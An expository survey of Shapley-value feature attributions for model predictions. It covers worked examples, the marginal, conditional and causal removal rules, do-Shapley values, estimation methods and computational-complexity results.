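# Shapley-value explanations of model predictions: fast approximation and counterfactual variants

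## What a Shapley explanation is and why it is expensive

A Shapley explanation takes one output of a predictive model, such as a credit score or a probability of disease, and divides it among the model's inputs. Each input, or feature, gets a number for how far it moved the output up or down from a starting level. The rule for dividing the output comes from cooperative game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s to share out a group's gains among its members. Applying the rule exactly to a model with n features requires a value for every subset of them, and the number of subsets doubles with each extra feature. Much of the research on these explanations is about ways to avoid this computation.

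Feature attributions are explanations that give every feature a number. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, open with the example of a passenger on the Titanic. A simple classifier put her chance of survival at 67%, against 32% for passengers overall. Being female raised the figure, travelling third class lowered it, and being an adult lowered it slightly. These contributions are specific to one passenger and one classifier. A neural network gave the same woman a lower chance because travelling third class reduced that model's prediction much more.

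Shapley's 1953 paper, *A value for n-person games* (put online by Cambridge University Press in 2009), uses three axioms to derive a unique value for the prospect of playing a game. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described this value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with applying the idea to single predictions. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) extended their method, and Lundberg and Lee (2017) gave the family its current name, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that six existing explanation methods share one form, a starting level plus one effect per feature, and that only Shapley values satisfy three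 desirable properties within that form.

### From a model to a game

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a rule that assigns a number to every possible group of them. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees choose to work that day. The problem is to decide how much credit each employee deserves, given the profit for every possible set of employees.

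In a Shapley explanation, the features are the players. A coalition is a subset of features that keep their values from the explained input while the others are removed. The value function v assigns each coalition S a number v(S), usually the model's expected output when only those features are known. The marginal contribution of feature i to S is the change in value when i joins S, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

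Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so a removed feature's value must be replaced, and there are several competing rules for choosing the replacement. The simplest takes the values from a second input, called the reference input.

Take a model that computes a score from three yes/no features, with yes as 1 and no as 0:

$$f = 20 + 30a + 10b + 20ac$$

The last term adds 20 points only if a and c are both yes. The explained input is (1,1,1), which scores 80, and the reference input is (0,0,0), which scores 20. An explanation has to account for the 60 points between them. Three features form eight coalitions:

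| Coalition | Input to the model (a, b, c) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0,0) | 20 |
| a | (1,0,0) | 50 |
| b | (0,1,0) | 30 |
| c | (0,0,1) | 20 |
| a, b | (1,1,0) | 60 |
| a, c | (1,0,1) | 70 |
| b, c | (0,1,1) | 30 |
| a, b, c | (1,1,1) | 80 |

The marginal contribution of c depends on what it is added to. Adding c to the empty set or to b changes the score by 0, while adding it to a changes the score by 20.

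### The formula, two ways

The Shapley value settles this by averaging. Let the features join one at a time, in some order, and record what each adds on arrival. Then repeat for every possible order and take the mean:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

Here π runs over all n! orders of the features, and P is the set of features that come before i in that order. For the example there are six:

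| Order of joining | a adds | b adds | c adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| a, c, b | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| b, a, c | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| b, c, a | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| **Mean** | **40** | **10** | **10** |

Many orders share the same set of predecessors, so the sum can run over subsets instead:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

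N is the set of all features. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, because the features before i can be arranged in |S|! ways and those after it in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two. For feature a, this gives 30/3 + 30/6 + 50/6 + 50/3 = 40, as before.

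Štrumbelj and Kononenko derive the same numbers in a way that makes their origin clearer. They define the interaction of a set of features as the set's value, measured from the starting level, minus the interactions of all its smaller subsets. In the example, only three interactions are nonzero: 30 for a alone, 10 for b alone, and 20 for a and c together. They then divide each interaction equally among the features in its set, so a gets its own 30 plus half of the 20, and c gets the other half. They prove that each feature's total always equals its Shapley value.

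### Why this rule

Four axioms single it out.

- **Efficiency.** The values add up to the full difference between the explained output and the starting level. In the example, 40 + 10 + 10 = 60.
- **Symmetry.** Two features that make the same difference to every coalition containing neither of them receive the same value.
- **Null player.** A feature that never changes the value of any coalition receives zero.
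- **Additivity.** If one game is the sum of two others, each feature's value is the sum of its values in those two. For a model that adds up the outputs of many small models, one can explain the parts and add the explanations.

No other rule satisfies all four. (Game theorists usually set the value of the empty coalition to zero. Subtracting 20 from every row of the coalition table would do that here and leave every marginal contribution unchanged.) But the rule gives a unique answer only after the value function is fixed. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, found that several techniques that all appeal to this uniqueness result give clearly different attributions for the same input, even when computed exactly.

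A much faster rule would be to remove each feature once from the full input and record the drop, which takes only n + 1 model runs. In the example the drops are 50, 10 and 20. They add up to 80 when there are only 60 points to explain, because the rule counts the joint effect of a and c in full for both features. The rule can also assign too little credit. Štrumbelj and Kononenko consider the expression "1 OR 1". Hiding either value leaves the result certain, so the rule gives both values zero, leaving the result unexplained. Their own method starts from the 3/4 chance of a true result when both values are unknown. Knowing either value raises that chance to 1, and each value receives 1/8, half of the rise. A method has to evaluate the smaller coalitions as well to detect this kind of redundancy in an arbitrary model.

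### The price of looking at every coalition

A query is one evaluation of the value function for one coalition. Exact computation for an arbitrary model takes 2ⁿ queries. The features share these queries, since the same table of coalition values serves all of them, but the table itself soon becomes impossible to fill. At a million queries a second:

| Features | Coalitions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about a millisecond |
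| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 18 minutes |
| 100 | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ | about 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

The last figure is roughly three million times the age of the universe, so faster hardware is no answer.

A single query may also need many runs of the model. If the value function averages over 100 reference inputs that stand in for the removed features, each query takes 100 runs. At a million runs a second, the 18 minutes for 30 features become about 30 hours. The computation takes even longer if each query requires training a new model without the missing features, as in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's earlier work.

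With ten features, calculating the formula over orders exactly still requires evaluating all 1,024 coalitions, because the 3,628,800 possible orders pass through every one of them. But the formula is an average, so we can estimate it from a sample of orders.

### Three meanings of "linear time"

Descriptions of faster methods often use the phrase "linear time". It can refer to three quite different things.

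For sampling, the phrase means **queries in proportion to the number of features, at a fixed error**. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) uses it for a method that draws random orders of the features and averages the resulting marginal contributions. Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculate how many samples are needed for 99% of the estimated contributions to fall within 0.01 of their true values, for a model that outputs a probability. In the worst case, it takes about 65,000 samples per feature, however many features there are. Each sample compares two runs of the model, so ten features could need 1.3 million runs, far more than the 1,024 needed for an exact calculation with a single reference input. With 30 features, sampling could need 3.9 million runs, while the exact calculation needs more than a billion.

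Real models usually vary less than the worst case allows, and in the reported tests most explanations took under a minute on a laptop. The exception was a heart arrhythmia data set with 279 features, where one explanation of one model took more than an hour.

Their error limit applies to each feature separately. A stricter demand is to limit the error of the whole list of values at once. *Adalina* (2026) gives a query complexity for this, meaning the number of queries that guarantees a stated error with a stated probability. It grows as

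$$\frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

where ε is the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of exceeding it. Doubling the features doubles this number, but halving the error quadruples it.

Linear time here refers only to the number of queries. Each query runs the model at least once, and a model with more features usually takes longer to run. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the total time as n multiplied by the time of one classification, so if the time per classification also grows in proportion to n, the total grows with n². Any later processing of the outputs, such as fitting a regression to them, takes additional time.

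A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. An algorithm that reads the tree's structure can compute exact Shapley values in time linear in the size of the tree, without querying the model on each coalition of features. This method works only for models built from trees.

**Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP explains a prediction in a fixed number of network passes.** A pass is one forward or backward calculation through the layers of a neural network. Deep SHAP computes Shapley values for the network's small components and combines them in a backward pass, which gives the values for all the features together. The number of passes does not rise with the number of features, though each pass takes more computation in a larger network. The result is approximate because the method combines the components by a linear rule that does not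 hold in the real network. More computing time does not reduce this error, whereas it brings a sampling method closer to the true values.

### What made up the output, and what would have to differ

Chen and colleagues list counterfactuals alongside feature attribution as another way to explain a model. A counterfactual explanation presents an altered version of the input that receives a different, usually desired, prediction. It shows the reader what would have to differ for the output to change, whereas an attribution shows what contributed to the current output.

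The two can point to different features. Suppose that the score in the running example measures risk, and that a lender turns down anyone who scores 65 or more. The applicant at (1,1,1) scores 80 and is turned down. Changing c alone to "no" lowers her score to 60, which gets her the loan. Changing b alone lowers it only to 70, which does not. Yet b and c have the same Shapley value, 10, because the attribution averages the effect of c over all orders, and c has no effect in the half where it joins before a. This applicant already has a, so changing c lowers her score by the full 20 points. A reader who used the Shapley values to decide what to change would have no reason to prefer c to b, and could easily pick b, leaving the applicant without a loan.

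Shapley and counterfactual explanations are still linked. Merrick and Taly interpret attributions as contrasts between an input and a reference input. In the example, the values 40, 10 and 10 explain why the applicant scored 80 rather than 20, the reference input's score. Choosing a different reference input changes the contrast and the values, and the formula allows that reference to be a counterfactual input.

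## Choosing the reference inputs and the rule for removing features

A prediction has no Shapley values until someone decides what the model will receive in place of a removed feature. The disagreement that Merrick and Taly found between exact methods shows up in a toy system that recommends applicants to a moving company. The system receives two facts about each applicant: whether the applicant is a man, and whether the applicant lifts well. In the example's population 90% of applicants are men, half lift well, and all the good lifters are men. One version of the system recommends every man and nobody else. Another recommends only men who lift well. Both give the top score of 1 to a man who lifts well, but the credit for that score depends on where the replacement values come from:

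| Source of the replacement values | All men: being a man | All men: lifting | Men who lift: being a man | Men who lift: lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who match the kept features | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| All applicants | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| All applicants, each feature drawn separately | 0.10 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Every possible value, equally often | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

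The totals differ because the starting level is the average score, which also depends on the replacement values. In the first row, lifting gets half the credit even though the system doesn't use it. This is because every good lifter in the population is a man, so once we know that an applicant lifts well, the expected score is already 1.

### Four rules

Let x be the explained input, S the coalition and S̄ the set of removed features. The first rule, which the previous section's three-feature example used, takes every removed value from one reference input r:

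$$v(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$$

The marginal rule averages over the data instead. It draws the removed features without regard to the values of the kept ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f(x_S, r^{(k)}_{\bar S})$$

Software computes the sum on the right, using a background sample of m reference inputs. Each reference input supplies all the removed values together, so the removed features keep their usual relations to one another and lose only their relation to the kept ones. Merrick and Taly prove that marginal Shapley values are the average of the values obtained by comparing the explained input with each reference input separately.

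The conditional rule draws the removed features only from cases that share the kept values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

Here the suitable reference inputs change with every coalition, so the values are no longer an average over one fixed set of contrasts.

The causal rule replaces observation with intervention:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right]$$

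The symbol *do*, from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that someone sets the features in S to these values from outside. Anything those features cause then changes with them, but their causes stay as they were. Computing this expectation requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects.

### A copied feature

Suppose that a model has two features and simply returns the first, x₁. The second, x₂, is an exact copy of x₁. Both are 1 or −1 equally often, so they average 0, and both are 1 in the explained input. The coalitions have these values:

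| Coalition | Marginal | Conditional | Causal, x₁ causes x₂ | Causal, x₂ causes x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values (x₁, x₂)** | **(1, 0)** | **(0.5, 0.5)** | **(1, 0)** | **(0.5, 0.5)** |

The three rules differ only in the row for x₂ alone. Under the marginal rule, x₁ still varies as usual when x₂ is kept, so the expected output stays at 0. Under the conditional rule, x₂ = 1 implies that x₁ is also 1. Under the causal rule, setting x₂ to 1 changes x₁ only if x₂ causes x₁.

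With a single reference input, the Shapley values depend on which one we pick. The average input, (0, 0), gives (1, 0). An actual case with both features at −1 gives (2, 0). A reference equal to the explained input gives (0, 0), because replacing features then leaves the input unchanged.

The main objection to using one reference input is that the choice is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model with sex among its features, explained against a reference of all zeros. The attribution to a man's sex is 0 if male is coded as 0 and −10 if male is coded as 1, although the two models make identical predictions. Using the average input as the reference avoids this problem with coding, but that input represents a person who is half male and half female. A single reference does make the contrast explicit, which helps when there is a natural comparison, such as a counterfactual input.

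The background sample also determines what a prediction is compared with. If it contains only older men, the values explain why one older man's predicted risk of death differs from that of other older men. A small sample makes the values vary from run to run.

### The dispute over marginal and conditional values

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation. Because this is hard to compute, they approximated it with the marginal expectation, which is equal to it if the features are independent. This left open which of the two a better method should estimate.

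Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation is itself the right definition. In their example, the model ignores x₂, which is a copy of another feature that takes the values 0 and 1. When both features are 1, the conditional rule still gives x₂ a value of 1/4. A nonzero conditional value is therefore not evidence that the model depends on the feature. This result is consistent with the null player axiom because the axiom applies to the game, not the model, and in the conditional game adding x₂ to the empty coalition raises its value.

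They argue for the marginal rule by distinguishing the features of a real person or object from the numbers that go into the algorithm, whose output we are trying to explain. Those numbers cause the output, whatever the causal relations among the real features. We can change one input without changing the others, so intervening on some inputs leaves the rest with their usual joint distribution, which is the distribution the marginal rule uses. SHAP software calls the marginal rule "interventional" for this reason, but the name is confusing now that other methods intervene on the real-world features.

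The objection to the marginal rule is that it gives the model unrealistic inputs. In the copied-feature example, when the coalition contains only x₁, the model receives the input (1, −1) half the time, even though the two copies never differ. This is harmless if the model just returns x₁, but a flexible model trained only on matching copies could output almost anything at (1, −1), and that output would affect the explanation. Chen and colleagues give the more ordinary example of weight and body mass index. The marginal rule combines a person's weight with somebody else's body mass index, while the conditional rule uses only plausible pairs.

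The conditional rule can also reveal relations that are not visible in the model's formula. Chen and colleagues suggest using it to detect whether a model relies on a protected characteristic through correlated features. In one model of mortality, body mass index received high conditional values although the model did not use it, because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use.

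The same property can mislead someone looking for discrimination. The first version of the moving company's system selects on sex alone, yet sex and lifting receive equal conditional values. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses sex directly needs the marginal rule. The conditional rule suits a search for indirect dependence, but a nonzero value shows only that the feature carries information about the prediction, not whether it is a harmful proxy or a harmless correlate.

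Both rules can give unequal credit to features that play identical parts in the formula, which some critics find strange. In the version that recommends only men who lift well, for example, the marginal rule gives lifting 0.45 and being a man only 0.05. Merrick and Taly regard this as an artefact of the population. Janzing and colleagues defend the same behaviour in a similar example, arguing that a value further from its average contributes more to an unusual output. Their defence is reasonable if the question is why this applicant scored above the average applicant, because nearly all applicants are men and only half lift well. A reference applicant with neither feature would better show how the formula treats its two inputs.

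Chen and colleagues recommend the marginal rule for explaining a model's functional form and the conditional rule for explaining what information the model depends on. That seems right, and it means that estimating Shapley values more accurately cannot settle which rule to use.

### Bringing in causes

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, reject the separation between the real features and the algorithm's inputs because they want an explanation to reflect how the features affect one another in the world. Their main example is a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., that predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December. Both days were about 13 degrees Celsius, which is cool for October and warm for December. Marginal Shapley values explained both predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. Causal Shapley values also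 gave credit to the season, which influences temperature, so they explained the two predictions differently.

Causal Shapley values split each feature's contribution into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the prediction when the feature takes its value and the distribution of the remaining features stays the same. The indirect effect comes from the resulting change in that distribution. Marginal values contain only direct effects. When x₂ causes x₁ in the copied-feature example, the 0.5 that x₂ receives is entirely indirect.

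Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues introduced, take a different route to the same aim. They average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects, and they usually keep the conditional rule for the removed features. Heskes and colleagues compare the methods under four causal structures. Applied to the copied feature, their results are:

| Relation between the copies | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric conditional |
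|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| x₂ causes x₁ | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| A third factor causes both | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Each influences the other | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

In the second row, the asymmetric method gives all the credit to the root cause and none to the only feature the model uses. This could suit a clear sequence of events in which the first set off the rest. On the two bicycle days, the method put most of the emphasis on the season.

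Asymmetric Shapley values drop the symmetry axiom, which makes them sensitive to causal links with zero effect. Heskes and colleagues show this with a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent yes/no features is "yes". When the output is 1, each feature receives 1/4. If the first feature is then said to precede the second, with a causal effect of zero, the asymmetric values change to 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second, while the marginal, conditional and causal values stay at 1/4.

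All causal variants require someone to supply the causal graph, which Chen and colleagues point out is unknown in the vast majority of applications. More data on the same features may not help, since the four structures in the table can produce exactly the same observations. A user who wrongly assumes that x₂ causes x₁ gets (0.5, 0.5) from the causal rule, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake.

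Heskes and colleagues require only a partial causal order of the features. The user sorts the features into groups, such as date, season and weather, says which groups come first, and states whether the features within each group share a common cause or influence one another. A formula then expresses every intervention in terms of conditional distributions that one can estimate from data. The user still has to make causal assumptions, but these are easier to supply than a complete graph.

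### do-Shapley values

Jung and colleagues proposed do-Shapley values in 2022. The value function is the expected outcome Y after an intervention, E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]. If Y is a model's prediction, this is the same as the causal rule. But Y can also be a real-world outcome, such as a salary or a patient's pain.

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with age, education, seniority and salary. When a coalition keeps only education, the marginal rule ignores the effect of education on seniority. The conditional rule includes that effect but also shifts the distribution of age, even though education doesn't affect age. An intervention on education changes seniority but not age. In this graph, its effect on salary is the expected salary at that level of education for each age, averaged over the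 ages in the population.

Jung and colleagues' method needs such a formula for each coalition, with separate models to estimate its terms, so n features can require up to 2ⁿ formulas. Parafita and colleagues instead train one causal model of the whole system, using the known graph and a learned function for each feature. They estimate each coalition's value by simulating the intervention in this model. This works only for identifiable effects, meaning those that the graph and the observed data together determine. Hidden common causes can make an effect unidentifiable.

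Their second contribution is a way to skip redundant coalitions. If every causal path from one feature to the outcome passes through a second feature, the first has no effect once the second is fixed. The algorithm detects such cases and reuses the earlier result. They state that the exact calculation can still take exponential time.

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) takes this further by grouping all coalitions that must have the same value and calling the smallest member of each group an irreducible set. Its algorithm finds the groups without listing every coalition, queries each group once and combines the results using the correct Shapley weights. Apart from searching the graph and making each query, the running time is linear in the number of irreducible sets, r.

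Here too, "linear time" can be misleading, because r can be as large as 2ⁿ. In a single chain of causes leading to the outcome, only the last feature in a coalition matters, so n features produce n + 1 distinct values, including the one for the empty coalition. If every feature affects the outcome directly, as in the common case where the outcome is the output of a model that reads every feature, no feature can block another and all 2ⁿ coalitions remain. The algorithm therefore helps most with outcomes in sparse causal systems, where many features act only through others.

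Since nobody knows r in advance, Witter and colleagues also provide an estimator for a fixed budget of queries. It never queries the same group twice, and it becomes exact once the budget reaches r. They report that its errors are several orders of magnitude below those of the best general-purpose estimators as the budget approaches r. They also prove that checking the n features one at a time is enough to establish identifiability for every coalition. Previously, one unidentifiable coalition could turn up late in a run and invalidate the whole estimate.

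### Estimating the conditional rule

The conditional rule requires averaging over cases that match the kept features, though it doesn't require a causal graph. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone who is 5.879 feet tall. A data set may contain nobody else of exactly that height, so the average would cover only one person. Accepting anyone within 0.025 feet helps a little, but matches become scarce again when the coalition contains many features.

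*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compares six kinds of estimator. The first four draw replacement values for the removed features and average the model's outputs. The last two use regression to predict the model's output from the kept features alone. This works because the conditional expectation of the output given those features is the prediction with the smallest mean squared error.

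| Estimator | How it obtains a coalition's value | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Draws from the training data, ignoring the kept values | Features with almost no dependence |
| Empirical | Gives similar training cases more weight | Coalitions with many similar cases |
| Parametric | Assumes a distribution, such as a Gaussian | Data close to the assumed distribution |
| Generative | Learns to fill in missing values | Unknown distributions, including categories |
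| Separate regressions | Fits one regression per coalition | Few features, or many predictions to explain |
| Shared regression | Fits one regression for all coalitions | Too many features for separate regressions |

Olsen and colleagues began with simulations because the true Shapley values are unknown for real data. They generated eight features from a Gaussian distribution, with the correlation between neighbouring features set to 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. They trained models ranging from linear regression to smooth curves with interactions on 1,000 cases, then explained the predictions for 250 others. Because they knew the distribution, they could compute the true conditional Shapley values to any precision and measure each estimator's average error.

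Parametric estimators that assumed the right distribution were usually the most accurate. The independence method did well when the features were independent but was often the least accurate when they were highly correlated. Generative methods generally came second at low to moderate correlation, and separate regressions improved as the correlation rose. When the researchers switched to a skewed distribution, a parametric method that assumed that distribution replaced the Gaussian method as the most accurate.

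They then tested the estimators on four real data sets, on abalone, diabetes, wine and income. They scored each estimator by the squared difference between its coalition values and the model's full output, averaged over coalitions and cases. A lower score means a better estimate of the conditional value function, but the lowest possible score is unknown. The best methods were mostly separate regressions of the same form as the model. For a random forest that predicted wine quality, separate random forests scored 0.071, compared with 0.118 for the Gaussian method and 0.145 for the independence method.

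Olsen and colleagues recommend a parametric method when its assumptions nearly hold, and otherwise suggest a generative method or separate regressions similar in form to the model being explained. They advise tuning the regressions, which improves accuracy but takes time. Their comparison somewhat favours the regressions, because they tuned those and left most other methods at default settings. It also covers at most 14 features. The study measures how well each method estimates conditional values, so the independence method's poor scores are not evidence against the marginal rule.

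### What one query costs

The rule for removing features determines how much computation each query takes, before any method reduces the number of queries. Let m be the number of reference inputs and K the number of random draws.

| Rule | Work for one query | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| One reference input | 1 model run | Choose the reference |
| Marginal | m model runs | Choose a background sample |
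| Conditional, by sampling | K draws and up to K model runs | Estimate the conditional distributions |
| Conditional, by regression | 1 run of the fitted regression | Fit one regression per coalition, or a shared one |
| Causal | K draws after an intervention and K model runs | Supply causal assumptions and fit the distributions |

Heskes and colleagues report that causal values have the same computational complexity as conditional values, and that both can require considerably more computation than marginal values because the sampling is harder. When do-Shapley values explain a real-world outcome, the causal model simulates that outcome, so there is no separate predictive model to run.

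In Olsen and colleagues' simulations, explaining 250 predictions by sampling took 250 draws for each of 254 coalitions (the empty and full coalitions need no sampling), or 15,875,000 model runs. These runs took about 3 seconds of processor time with a linear model and around 35 minutes with a more complex smooth model. For the slower model, the Gaussian method took nearly 9 seconds per explanation. One set of separate regressions took about 100 seconds to train and then explained all 250 predictions in half a second.

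That advantage shrinks quickly as features are added, because the number of regressions grows with the number of coalitions. On the income data, the 14 features required 16,382 regressions. The most accurate version took 35 days of processor time, nearly all of it for training. A generative neural network scored almost as well after five and a half days. Such a network learns the feature distribution without using the predictive model, so researchers can train it once and reuse it to explain other models on the same data.

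## Computing exact values when the model allows it

The Shapley formula gives the same weight to all coalitions of the same size. To find the value of feature i, we therefore need only n totals, one for each size k that a coalition without i can have:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{k!\,(n-k-1)!}{n!}\,D_k,\qquad D_k=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\},\ |S|=k}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

For feature c in the running example, the totals are 0, 20 and 20. Multiplying them by the weights 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 and adding the results gives 10. Summing over coalitions one by one would still take 2ⁿ queries, but the structure of some models allows the totals to be computed directly, which makes exact values practical to compute even with hundreds of features.

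### Which models are easy to explain

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input size n, such as n² or n³. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as deciding whether a large puzzle has a solution, and #P-hard problems are at least as hard as counting all the solutions. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for either kind of problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

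Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that if the features are independent, computing the Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's expected output, up to a polynomial amount of extra work. One direction of the proof is simple because the Shapley values add up to the model's output minus its expected output, so subtracting their sum from the output gives the expected output.

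The other direction recovers the totals from expectations. Take yes/no features, and let p be the probability that a feature has its explained value. Raise each p to (p + z)/(1 + z) for some positive number z, and call the new expected output E_z. Then

$$(1+z)^n\,E_z = v_0 + v_1 z + v_2 z^2 + \dots + v_n z^n$$

where v_k is the combined value of all coalitions of size k. Computing E_z for n + 1 different choices of z gives n + 1 linear equations, enough to find all the v_k. Doing this once with feature i fixed at "yes" and once with it fixed at "no" supplies what D_k requires. Van den Broeck and colleagues then extend the result to features with any finite number of values.

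It follows that exact Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees when the features are independent. For logistic regression the same computation is #P-hard, which is surprising because the model is so simple. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability.

The proof relies on counting the ways to choose numbers from a list so that they add up to exactly half the total. Suppose the numbers 1, 2 and 3 are the weights of three yes/no features, and the curve is so steep that the output is practically 1 if the chosen numbers add up to more than 3 and practically 0 otherwise. Three of the eight possible inputs have sums above 3, so the average output is about 3/8. By symmetry, three others have sums below 3, which leaves two with sums of exactly 3, {3} and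 {1, 2}. A fast way to compute the average output for any weights would therefore also give a fast way to count the solutions for any list.

So a model can be easy to run but hard to explain, because a prediction uses one input while its explanation depends on averages over exponentially many. However, these theorems describe the hardest models in a class. The puzzle is hard only when the numbers have many digits, and a logistic regression with ten features is easy to explain exactly because it has only 1,024 coalitions.

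Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, identify a broad class of yes/no classifiers whose exact Shapley values are easy to compute when the features are independent. Each classifier is represented as a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit must be decomposable, meaning that the inputs to an AND gate never share a feature, and deterministic, meaning that at most one input to an OR gate can be true at a time. Their example accepts a conference paper if it follows the guidelines and passes a second test. The second test uses three other features, so the two conditions share none. It can be passed in two ways, one requiring a deep theoretical result and the other requiring its absence, so both can never hold at once.

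Under these conditions, probabilities multiply at AND gates and add at OR gates. The totals for each coalition size combine in a similar way, so an algorithm can compute them gate by gate from the inputs to the output. Decision trees meet these conditions because an input reaches exactly one leaf. If a class of circuits fails either condition, the problem becomes #P-hard.

Approximation does not always help with the hard cases. Arenas and colleagues consider formulas that join several ANDs with one OR. For these, no efficient randomized algorithm can guarantee a small relative error, even if each AND contains at most two features and none is negated. Such an algorithm also cannot reliably tell which of two features has the larger value. Both results depend on widely believed assumptions about computational complexity. They are compatible with Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling guarantees,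 which limit the absolute error. An estimate accurate to within 0.01 is little help in determining a true value of 0.0001, or which of two such values is larger.

### How the removal rule changes the difficulty

All of this assumed independent features, for which the marginal and conditional rules agree. When features depend on one another, the conditional rule becomes intractable even in simple cases. In a naive Bayes distribution, one variable influences all the others, which are otherwise independent. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that computing exact conditional values for this distribution is NP-hard, even for a model that just returns one of its features.

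The same model is #P-hard to explain when the distribution is a table of data, even though one pass over the rows gives the expected output of any model. Each conditional expectation divides by the number of rows that match the coalition. That number varies between coalitions, so the values no longer combine into simple totals.

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, classify the problem by model, distribution and removal rule. Together with the earlier theorems, their results give this picture, where "hard" means that a polynomial-time algorithm would overturn a standard assumption of complexity theory:

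| Model | One reference input | Marginal rule, data table | Conditional rule, data table | Either rule, independent features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, a decision tree, or trees whose outputs are added | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard | Polynomial |
| Trees that vote for a class | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Neural network with sigmoid units | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The polynomial-time results for the marginal rule also cover hidden Markov models, which are distributions where an unseen state links the features. Independent features and data tables are special cases of these models.

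The second row matters in practice because many classifiers are collections of trees. Marzouk and colleagues prove it by turning 3-SAT, an NP-hard problem, into the problem of computing an explanation. 3-SAT gives a list of m conditions on yes/no variables and asks whether any assignment meets them all. For each condition, they build a tree that votes "yes" exactly when the condition holds and an extra feature is also "yes". They then add m − 1 trees that always vote "no". A majority of the 2m − 1 votes requires a "yes" from all m of the first trees, so every condition has to hold.

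We now explain the input in which every feature is "yes", using all "no" as the reference. Each coalition corresponds to one assignment of the variables. The extra feature contributes 1 to a coalition that meets every condition and 0 to any other, so its Shapley value is positive exactly when a solution exists. Computing that value is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists, even with the simplest removal rule. This difficulty disappears if we explain the average or sum of the trees' outputs, before any vote or threshold, because additivity then lets us treat each tree separately.

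### Linear and additive models

For a linear model with weights wᵢ, adding feature i to a coalition replaces its mean with its actual value. Under the marginal rule, this changes the expected output by the same amount whatever else the coalition contains, so

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$$

If a model adds 3 points per year of age, a 50-year-old in a population with a mean age of 40 receives 30 points for age. Once the means are known, computing all n values takes n subtractions and n multiplications. Under the marginal rule, the formula holds even for correlated features, and with a single reference input r it becomes wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). Under the conditional rule, the formula is guaranteed to hold only if the features are independent.

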